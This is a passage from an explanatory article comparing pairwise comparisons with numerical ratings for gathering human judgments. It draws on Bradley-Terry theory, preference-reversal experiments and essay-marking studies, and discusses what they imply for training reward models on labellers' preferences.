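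The total squared error over all items grows in proportion to d²σ²/n with a complete graph or an expander, and at least in proportion to d³σ²/n with a dumbbell. If the number of items, d, doubles and the number of judgments, n, stays the same, the error becomes four times as large with a complete graph or an expander and at least eight times as large with a dumbbell.

Suppose judges make 24,510 comparisons among 100 items. A dumbbell with 50 items in each half connects 2,451 pairs, so each connected pair gets ten comparisons. Judges will place the items within each half precisely, but the developer will have only ten judgments, all of the same pair, to learn how one half compares with the other.

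Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire with one unit of resistance. Their upper limit on the error in the estimated difference between two items has two parts. One grows with the square root of the resistance between the items, and the other shrinks as the whole graph becomes better connected. In the example, the resistance between two typical items on opposite sides of the dumbbell is 0.108. If judges had spread the same number of comparisons over a complete graph, it would be 0.004. The first part of the limit is therefore about five times as large for the dumbbell.

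A complete graph, which compares every pair, needs 4,950 comparisons for 100 items. Shah and colleagues recommend an expander when judgments are scarce, and by their rule 1,000 comparisons are enough for an expander in which each item is compared with ten others. Comparing every item with the same central item also works well in theory, while a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbours works badly. They tested five patterns with 140 workers on each of three tasks (circles, ages and city distances). The results broadly followed the theory, with the complete graph best and the chain worst.

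Preference data for language models often has a worse structure than a dumbbell. Labellers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no line joins the answers to different prompts. A reward model still scores every answer by applying what it has learned from one prompt to others, but no human choice sets the level of one prompt's answers relative to another's.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method based on comparisons alone can reliably find the model that people would most prefer. Suppose one version of a model corrects a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt. Comparisons show that each change is an improvement but not which is worth more. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. Models trained with these judgments did better on benchmarks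 such as Arena-Hard than models trained on comparisons alone.

### What badly calibrated ratings still contain

Judges use rating scales differently, so many researchers have concluded that they should keep only each judge's ranking of the items unless they can model those differences. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this discards usable information. The data-processing inequality does apply here, because they compare ratings with the rankings derived from those same ratings. But the inequality guarantees only that ratings are no worse than rankings, and Wang and Shah show that they are strictly better.

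In the simplest case, two reviewers each rate one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives better papers higher ratings. Neither reviewer has seen both papers, so there is no ranking to use, and anyone who ignores the ratings can only guess. Always choosing the paper with the higher rating may do no better than guessing, since one reviewer may be so generous that whichever paper they rate always scores higher.

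Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the higher-rated paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the ratings:

P(choose the higher-rated paper) = (1 + w) / 2, where for example w = gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose the papers have true values of 4 and 7. The first reviewer would rate them 1 and 5, and the second would rate them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse paper, the ratings are 1 and 8, a gap of 7, and the rule picks the better paper 94% of the time. If the reviewers swap papers, the worse paper gets a 6 and the better one a 5. The gap is then only 1, and the rule picks the better paper 25% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beats guessing because the gap is larger when the more generous reviewer has the better paper.

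The advantage is guaranteed but can be tiny. If one reviewer reports the true values and the other adds 100 to them, the same rule is right only 50.01% of the time. When reviewers are well calibrated, the rule does worse than simply choosing the higher rating. If both report the true values of 4 and 7, choosing the higher rating is always right, but the random rule is right only 88% of the time. Wang and Shah also prove that no rule without a random element can guarantee to beat guessing in this setting. They have in mind careful work such as reviewing scientific papers and exclude quick crowd work, where people's ratings may contradict their own comparisons, so the theorem does not conflict with the Mechanical Turk results. It shows that a developer who already has ratings should not automatically reduce them to a ranking.

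### Collecting both

Developers can also collect ratings and comparisons together. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated this for 100 items, with comparisons that cost eight times as much as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They first used ratings to find promising items, then concentrated the comparisons on those. With the largest budget, the estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.6 when all the money went to one method, and at over 0.9 when each method got at least a tenth of it. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which comparisons gradually replace ratings as the best items emerge.

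The gain depends on how accuracy is measured. Fageot and colleagues gave far more weight to the best items, which thumbs-up ratings separate poorly because nearly all of them get a thumbs-up. A mixture was no better than comparisons alone when every item counted equally, both kinds of judgment cost the same, and the pairs were random. The largest budget would cover 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most labelling projects could collect. The judges were simulated, so the results do not show how noisy real people would be under either method.

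## How seeing two options together changes the judgment

Comparisons and ratings differ in how much error they contain, but research on judgment shows that they can also differ in which option comes out ahead. People who see two options together may prefer one, while people who see them separately prefer the other, and collecting more judgments doesn't settle the disagreement. This matters for language models because a labeller usually sees two answers side by side, while a user normally sees only one.

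### Two second-hand dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, while others saw only one. These were their average offers:

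| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

The reversal comes from whether the students saw one dictionary or both. It can't come from a difference between choosing and rating, because all the students named a price. The $4 gap between the groups that saw only one dictionary is weak evidence on its own, since a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. But the change in the gap between the two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

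Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it by its cover. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries and gives that more weight.

To test this, Hsee asked another 112 students what salary they would offer two programmers. One had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had a 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more ($33,200 against $31,200). Students who saw only one candidate offered far more when that candidate had the good grades ($32,700 against $26,800). They also said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the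 number of programs meant.

People gave numbers in both experiments, but the same change happens when they compare two options instead of rating each one separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1992 experiment about a dispute between neighbours. When people compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but 71% rated the equal split higher when they judged the settlements one at a time.

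The reversal can disappear if people who see one item know the usual range of values. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced one or both of two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), but the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), and students who saw one offered more for the one with the larger capacity ($256 against $212). Hsee told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on most players. These students offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

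Hsee and colleagues found a similar effect on ratings. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Without further information, students gave an average rating of 5.1 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 to one with 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Ratings therefore appear weak partly because raters lack information, which a developer could supply by showing them examples of bad, average and excellent answers.

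Hsee (1998) reported that when people each saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their close replication of that work as mostly successful.

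In these cases, comparing the options side by side seems to lead to better judgments. Someone who uses a dictionary for years will benefit from the extra entries, even if they couldn't have told in the shop whether the number of entries was good. Similarly, a person reading one summary may not notice that it leaves out an important fact, but a judge who sees the fact in a second summary will. A reward model trained on separate ratings could miss such omissions and still fit those ratings very well, so a good fit would not reveal the problem.

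### Differences nobody notices in use

Comparing can also draw attention to differences that don't matter. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes a man who carefully compared two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers in a soundproof room and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and they soon ended up in the basement.

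People who compare options overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter to someone who has only one of them. Hsee and Zhang call this the distinction bias. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9. One group considered four sales figures together, and each of the other groups considered only one.

| Copies sold | Happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen |
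|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who saw one figure cared mostly about whether anyone had bought the book. Going from 0 to 80 copies added about 5 points, while going from 80 to 240 added only 0.7. For people who saw all four figures, going from 0 to 80 added 1.7 points and going from 80 to 240 added 5.2. If we trained one model on each group's scores, the two models would learn nearly opposite lessons about which improvement is worth more.

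A second experiment, with 243 students in China, is closer to a labeller's position. Students could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some were told to choose for other students and make them as happy as possible, knowing that those students would never hear of the alternative. Of these, 65% picked the failure and the large chocolate. But students who got that combination rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.41 for those who got the success and the small chocolate. The larger chocolate gave no more pleasure than the smaller one. Students who chose for themselves made the same mistake.

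The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. The poetry result held, but one about lists of pleasant and unpleasant words did not. The study did not repeat the chocolate experiment, the one that shows people choosing badly for others. Hsee and Zhang also found an exception. When students imagined getting a grade for the poems instead of selling copies, seeing one grade or several made almost no difference, because students already know what a B is worth. People with a firm standard for judging single items should be less prone to the bias.

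The experiments measured how happy people felt, which is only part of what makes an answer good. A user may never notice a wrong dose in medical advice, but it can still harm them. A labeller who spots the error by comparing two answers is right to weigh it heavily. Distinction bias is a reason to distrust comparisons on qualities that matter only if the user notices them, such as slightly smoother prose. To judge those qualities, a developer could show each answer to a different group of people and ask how satisfied they are.

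### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Even the same person can rank two options differently depending on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. A typical pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

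The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the risky one. The opposite reversal, choosing the risky bet but asking more for the safe one, occurred in only 3% of all pairs. If carelessness were the cause, the two kinds of reversal should have been much closer in number.

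Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. On average, the students priced the risky bets $3.56 above expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

The effect also appears when people play for real money. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after making each decision three times, and 56% of their safe-bet choices still ended in a reversal. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic) later found the same pattern in Las Vegas. Economists expected better incentives to remove it, but *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports that many later experiments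 reproduced it easily.

A single score for each bet therefore can't predict both choices and prices, so a developer must decide which it should predict. This may be a problem for Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to add judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, because people may weigh qualities differently when they set a price than when they choose. The problem may be smaller for text than for bets. The amount a bet can win is a sum of money, so people can easily start from it when they set a price, and a chatbot's answer usually contains nothing similar.

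The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary rating scales than about prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the chance of winning. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, likewise found that people's ratings of how much they liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they would pay.

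### When the most important quality decides

In 1988 the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described another way that choices differ from numerical answers. They asked people about two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and reduce annual deaths to 500, and the other would cost $12 million and reduce them to 570. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that would save more lives.

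In a task called matching, other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Suppose the missing number is the $55 million cost of the programme that saves more lives, and someone writes $40 million. That person finds the programmes equally good at $40 million, so at $55 million they should prefer the cheaper one. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

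The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Two-thirds of the choosers acted as if a life was worth at least that much, but almost everyone who did the matching task named a figure that implied less. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect, meaning that the most important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. People who are choosing can pick whichever option is better on the attribute they care about most, while matching forces them to decide how much of one attribute they would trade for the other. The gap was about half as large in their problem about hiring an engineer, so the road safety figures are an extreme case.

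Here everyone saw both options, so viewing them separately can't explain the effect. The effect implies that scores based on choices exaggerate the importance of whatever judges think matters most. If that is accuracy, a slightly more accurate answer may beat one that is much easier to read. A developer might welcome this, but the resulting score isn't a reliable measure of how much readability people would give up for accuracy.

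### Choices that go round in circles

A single score per item requires choices to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969 Tversky designed five bets to get people to break this rule. The first paid $5 with a probability of 7/24, and each bet after it paid 25 cents less than the one before but was 1/24 more likely to win, down to $4 with a probability of 11/24. He showed the probabilities as slices of a circle, so that people could hardly see the difference in probability between neighbouring bets.

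He expected people to choose the bet with the larger prize when two bets looked about equally likely to win, and the bet more likely to win when the difference in odds was obvious. They would then prefer the first bet to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. He tested 18 students, selected eight who seemed inclined to do this, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the circular preferences he had predicted.

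The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The three items have identical records, so the model gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference.

Individuals probably violate transitivity less often than Tversky's result suggests. He had selected his participants for this tendency, and when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 with a stricter test, only one of the eight clearly violated transitivity. Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between bets and sums of money. Their choices varied from one occasion to the next but were mostly transitive in a looser sense: if someone usually chose A over B and B over C, they usually chose A over C.

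A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If one judge ranks three answers ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their choices gives all three answers the same score, even though no judge ranked them as equal.

Loomes and Pogrebna also offer the best evidence on whether people have stable preferences. They inferred how much each person valued a bet from that person's repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. With these inferred values, the classic reversals largely disappeared, but they returned strongly when the same people stated the values directly. People were quite consistent within each method, but the two methods gave different values. This favours comparisons as a basis for a single score, since people's choices were mostly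 consistent with one. It doesn't show that the score measures how much people would value an item seen alone.

### How a third option changes the choice

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding a third option can change those odds. When they added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the original two options but not clearly worse than the other, more people chose the option that was clearly better than the decoy.

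Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less...*, ran several versions of this experiment, each with about 400 people. In the first, people considered a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star one 15 minutes away. The decoy was a one-star restaurant that was also 15 minutes away. Some people chose, and others said how much they would pay for dinner at each. The table shows how many preferred the option that the decoy was meant to help:

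| | Choice, no decoy | Choice, decoy | Price, no decoy | Price, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of restaurants | 33% | 63% | 2% | 6% |
| Apartments | 52% | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| Second pair of restaurants | 30% | 52% | 91% | 92% |

The decoy changed people's choices by 21 to 30 percentage points but had no significant effect on the prices they named. Lee and colleagues think this is because people setting a price also consider what similar things cost elsewhere. But prices are not obviously closer to the truth. In the last row, without a decoy, 70% of people chose a four-star restaurant 5 minutes away over a five-star one 25 minutes away, yet 91% of those naming prices would pay more at the five-star one.

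In the apartment experiment, people in the "choice" group rated how likely they were to choose each apartment on a scale from 1 to 9, and the decoy still swayed them. So giving labellers a numerical scale won't necessarily protect their judgments from decoys if they see all the options at once.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the decoy effect. In 2014 Yang and Lynn tried 91 versions and found a reliable effect in only 11. Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued the same year that the effect depends on describing the options with numbers, and often vanishes when people see pictures or try the products. Because a chatbot's answers are not tables of numbers, the large effects found with restaurants may not carry over to them.

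The wording of the question can also affect judgments unpredictably. Choosing one option and rejecting the other should give the same result. With real lotteries, Lee and colleagues found that 93% of people favoured one lottery when choosing which ticket to get, but only 58% did when choosing which to give up. Yet *Accentuation and compatibility*, which repeated eight older problems of this type with 1,026 people, found no overall effect. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect.

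A labeller who sees only two answers sees no decoy. Asking for a ranking of several answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is riskier because developers then break the ranking into pairs and treat each pair as if the labeller had not seen the other answers. If a decoy raises the share of people preferring one answer from 33% to 63%, as with the first pair of restaurants, that answer's Bradley-Terry score rises by 1.24 relative to the other answer's. The reward model would learn that the answer is better, even though only the set of alternatives has changed.

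## Evidence from marking students' essays

Judging an essay resembles judging a chatbot's answer more closely than pricing a bet does, because an essay takes several minutes to read and has no true score. In England, one examiner usually marks each essay in a national examination. The mark scheme describes several levels of performance, each covering a range of marks, and the examiner chooses a level and then a mark within it. Another examiner might choose a different mark, but exam boards rarely pay a second examiner to mark the same essay.

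Some researchers propose replacing marking with a method called comparative judgement. Examiners see two essays on a screen and click on the better one. They have a short description of the skills to look for but no detailed mark scheme, and they don't have to explain their choices. Each essay appears in many pairs, usually judged by several examiners, and the Bradley-Terry model turns its wins and losses into a score. The scores average about zero, so the exam board converts them into marks. The method cancels out differences in examiners' severity, but it replaces one careful reading of each essay with many quick ones.

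### How many comparisons an essay needs

Researchers usually report the reliability of these scores as

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

where SD is the standard deviation of the essays' scores and MSE is the average squared standard error of a score. If SD² is 4 and the MSE is 1, three-quarters of the variation between scores reflects real differences between essays, and the reliability is 0.75. More comparisons reduce the standard errors and so raise the reliability.

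A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments found that each piece of work must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, checked this advice on 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. For a reliability of 0.80, they recommend ten comparisons per item, meaning the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items. 100 essays therefore need 1,000 comparisons. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears in 20, which roughly agrees with the 2019 findings.

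Kinnear and colleagues chose 0.80 because the formula tends to give higher figures than a more direct test. In that test, researchers split the judges randomly into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. Across all 101 datasets, the median was 0.91 by the formula and 0.79 by the direct test. Part of the gap arises because each group supplies only half the data. When Kinnear and colleagues also applied the formula to half the data, the correlation was above 0.70 in 32 of the 35 cases where the formula gave a figure above 0.80.

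The number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in reliability. When members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas in three tasting sessions, reliability stayed below 0.80 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. This is probably because people like different foods. Developers who collect preferences about the style of a chatbot's answers may have the same problem.

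The 2019 meta-analysis also found that reliability was more likely to level off with experts, and with students judging one another's work, than with novices. Once it levelled off, a lot of extra effort brought only a small gain. This suggests that projects using novices should plan for more comparisons.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little, because the result is predictable. Some systems therefore use earlier results to pair essays with similar scores, a method called adaptive comparative judgement. Early results looked impressive. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

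However, adaptive pairing can exaggerate the differences between essays. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software gives it a high score and then pairs it mostly with other high-scoring essays, some of which were also lucky. It is rarely compared with the ordinary essays that would show its score is too high. Chance differences therefore remain in the scores and increase SD². If SD² rises from 4 to 9 while the MSE stays at 1, the reported reliability rises from 0.75 to 0.89, although the judges are no more accurate.

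Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam students in England take at about 16. One group of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, and another compared random pairs. In the final published figures, reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random ones. Examiners then compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which showed how much adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of scores. Correcting for this lowered the reliability for adaptive pairs from 0.97 to 0.84.

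Even the corrected figure is higher than 0.72, but the adaptive scores were no better at predicting students' other results. Their correlations with coursework marks and English literature results were 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for the scores from random pairs. Kinnear and colleagues found signs of the same inflation in other datasets. Among those with similar numbers of comparisons per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairs and 0.85 without. Developers who choose pairs adaptively should therefore measure reliability on a separate set of random pairs.

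### Rebuilding comparisons from ordinary marks

Comparative judgement often predicts other results better than a single examiner's mark. But it also uses many more judgments per essay and a statistical model, and either could explain the improvement. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher separated these explanations using the same 150 essays, which 17 other examiners had already marked in the ordinary way.

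They went through the comparisons of random pairs one at a time and replaced each choice with one based on marks. If judge 10 had compared essays 108 and 20, they looked up the marks that marker 10 had given to those two essays and declared the one with the higher mark the winner. They broke ties at random. They then calculated scores from these rebuilt comparisons just as they would from real ones, and correlated the scores with the students' coursework and literature results:

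| Source of the score | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
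| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other", and that comparative judgement works because it combines many judgments and analyses them well. Unlike the 17 markers, the judges who made the real comparisons had experience of marking this examination, which gave them an advantage.

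With only about 125 students, small differences in the table mean little. A correlation of 0.57 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way, although comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because they use the same students. The data can rule out a large advantage for real comparisons but not a small one.

Some of the benefit comes from statistics, as the adjusted marks show. Benton and Gallacher subtracted each marker's average from that marker's marks and divided by the marker's standard deviation, which removes differences in markers' severity and in the spread of their marks. This closed a third of the gap between single marks and real comparisons on coursework, and half of it on literature.

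Jones, in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, tried the reverse, replacing the modelled scores in published comparative judgement studies with raw ones. This made the results less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases. The two findings are compatible, because comparisons have no judge severity to adjust for. Jones's result also fits Shah and Wainwright's proof that counting wins can rank items well. If the model is often unnecessary, the main advantage of comparative judgement over a single mark is probably the number of judgments.

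Ordinary marking took less time than pairwise comparison. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, so 13.4 comparisons per essay took 23.5 minutes. Averaging two marks predicted other results about as well and took 14 minutes. The marking time is a rough estimate, because markers reported only their total time for two questions, which was about 11 minutes. Benton and Gallacher used 7 minutes for the essay. Dividing the total in proportion to the marks available gives 8 minutes, but two marks would still take only 16.

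The rebuilt comparisons came from slow, detailed marking, so each one took about 14 minutes of work, four times as long as a real comparison. The real comparisons were equally good. Comparing may help people judge well quickly, or detailed marking may waste time and a quick rating would do just as well.

### Quick marks against quick comparisons

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested quick ratings directly. They simplified the mark scheme so that examiners chose only a level, not a mark within it. Each essay received only two scores, one from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and one from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy.

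The researchers recruited 15 experienced examiners and used 450 handwritten GCSE essays, with a different set of 150 for each of three methods. Ten of the examiners gave level marks, five for each essay. All 15 compared pairs, about 20 per essay, and also ranked essays in packs of ten. The researchers then discarded some of the judgments at random to see what a smaller budget would have produced. They measured how well each method predicted the same student's mark for a similar essay in another examination:

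| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Level marks | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Level marks | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Level marks | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Level marks | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
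| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Three level marks and ten comparisons predicted the other essay equally well, but the comparisons took almost twice as long. The marking software recorded an average of 3.65 minutes for a pair, 3.13 minutes for a level mark and 8.92 minutes for a full mark. The hours for 1,000 essays are therefore

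ten comparisons per essay: 1,000 × 10 ÷ 2 × 3.65 minutes = 18,250 minutes, or 304 hours

three level marks per essay: 1,000 × 3 × 3.13 minutes = 9,390 minutes, or 157 hours

The division by two is there because each comparison counts for both essays. A comparison takes only about 1.8 minutes per essay, less than a level mark, but the examiners needed more than three times as many comparisons. A single level mark also predicted the other essay about as well as a full mark, in roughly a third of the time. Choosing an exact mark within a level apparently added very little, much as finer scales did not help Miller's and Pollack's subjects.

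This is good evidence that quick ratings can compete with quick comparisons, but not that they are better at a given level of accuracy. The differences in prediction between level marks, comparisons and packs were not statistically significant. Three or more level marks did significantly better than one full mark, as did 18.7 comparisons, but ten comparisons did not. The methods also used different essays. Walland and Benton accepted this weakness because examiners would have judged an essay faster the second time they read it, which would have distorted the timings.

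The reliability figures for level marks and comparisons are a poor guide because the researchers had to calculate them differently. The hours exclude training and checking, which might take less time for comparisons because examiners don't have to learn a mark scheme. The experiment covered only one type of essay from one exam board.

Packs of ten had the highest reliability in the table but among the lowest correlations with the other essay. Some of this was due to chance in the sample, because full marks also predicted less well for those essays (0.60, against 0.64 for the essays in the comparison set). But 7.5 packs per essay improved on full marks by only 0.04, while 18.7 comparisons improved on them by 0.10, so the high reliability did not bring better prediction. Developers who break a labeller's ranking of several answers into pairs have a further reason to distrust high reliability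 figures. A ranking of ten answers yields 45 pairs, all from one person's ordering, and *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin) cites earlier work suggesting that treating such pairs as independent inflates reliability.

Comparisons did better on history essays. In their study for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, Holmes and colleagues collected marks, rankings and comparisons for answers to three history questions from the AS level, an exam students usually take at 17. They analysed one question in detail. About four comparisons per answer predicted the student's mark on another paper as well as one examiner's mark did, and five predicted it as well as two examiners' marks. Five comparisons took 12.5 minutes per answer, while marking it twice took up to 30 minutes.

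However, Holmes and colleagues did not time the marking, but assumed it took about as long as ranking. Examiners reported that ranking took 15 minutes per answer on average, though their totals for the same task ranged from 4 to 40 hours. If marking had taken 9 minutes, as in Walland and Benton's data, marking twice would have taken 18 minutes and the advantage of comparisons would have been much smaller. Five comparisons was also close to the point where the statistical model began to break down, so an exam board would need to collect more to be safe.

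In Walland and Benton's data, a full mark was worth between four and six comparisons, close to the four that Holmes and colleagues found. At that ratio, comparing essays takes about as long as marking them in full.

### When ranking made marking worse

Exam boards could also use comparisons to train examiners who then mark in the usual way. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ten examiners and AS-level history essays. In the usual training, examiners practised applying the mark scheme and got feedback from the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. In the new version, they practised ranking essays from best to worst before learning to give them marks. Every examiner did both kinds of training, on different questions, and marked 50 essays after each.

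In the experiment by Greatorex and colleagues, examiners' marks were significantly less reliable after the ranking exercise, although they were slightly more reliable for the very best and worst essays. This suggests that practice at ranking essays does not teach people where the boundaries between marks lie. The researchers measured the marks given after the exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that rankings themselves are unreliable. Holmes and colleagues measured rankings directly, giving examiners a few sample answers as reference points, and found them about as consistent as marks. The average correlation with the principal examiner's order was 0.59 for rankings and 0.57 for marks, a difference easily explained by chance.

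### Rewarding different qualities

Comparisons and marks can also differ because they measure different things. In *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment*, McMahon and Jones (2014) had 154 students at an Irish school write up a chemistry experiment on how well potassium chloride dissolves. Five teachers made 1,550 comparisons of the reports, choosing the one that showed more scientific understanding. Two of them also marked every report with a detailed scheme. Students got more credit for scientific understanding in the comparisons and more credit for recalling facts in the marks.

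A school that wants to reward understanding might prefer the comparisons, but the result may be due more to the instructions than to comparing. The teachers looked for understanding when they compared reports and followed a list of points when they marked them. If they had instead rated each report for understanding from 1 to 10, their ratings might have agreed with the comparisons. The comparisons also took notably longer. Five teachers dividing the marking would have had about 31 reports each, but each made 310 comparisons, so comparing would have saved time only if a teacher could make more than ten comparisons in the time it took to mark one report.

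Random error lowers the correlation between comparisons and marks, so a low correlation does not prove that they measure different qualities. Holmes and colleagues cite correlations of 0.63 for the geography essays that Whitehouse and Pollitt studied and 0.54 for English literature papers, and point out that two examiners marking such work often agree no better. Benton and Gallacher allowed for this error in their study of English essays. The scores from random pairs had a reliability of 0.72, so their expected correlation with the average of 17 marks was at most √0.72, or 0.85, even if that average were perfect and measured exactly the same skill. The actual correlation was 0.80, so the two methods measured nearly the same thing in these essays.

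They also checked whether examiners making quick comparisons used length as a shortcut. Very short essays scored badly and very long ones did no better than average ones, and the pattern was much the same for comparisons and marks. But all the judges were experienced examiners, who may know better than to reward length, so paid labellers without that experience could behave differently. Judges can also share biases that have nothing to do with the work. Benton and Gallacher quote a 1996 study in which judges compared videos from an English speaking test. It found that the candidates' personalities, nationalities and physical attractiveness influenced the judges to some extent.

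## Comparing and rating the output of language models

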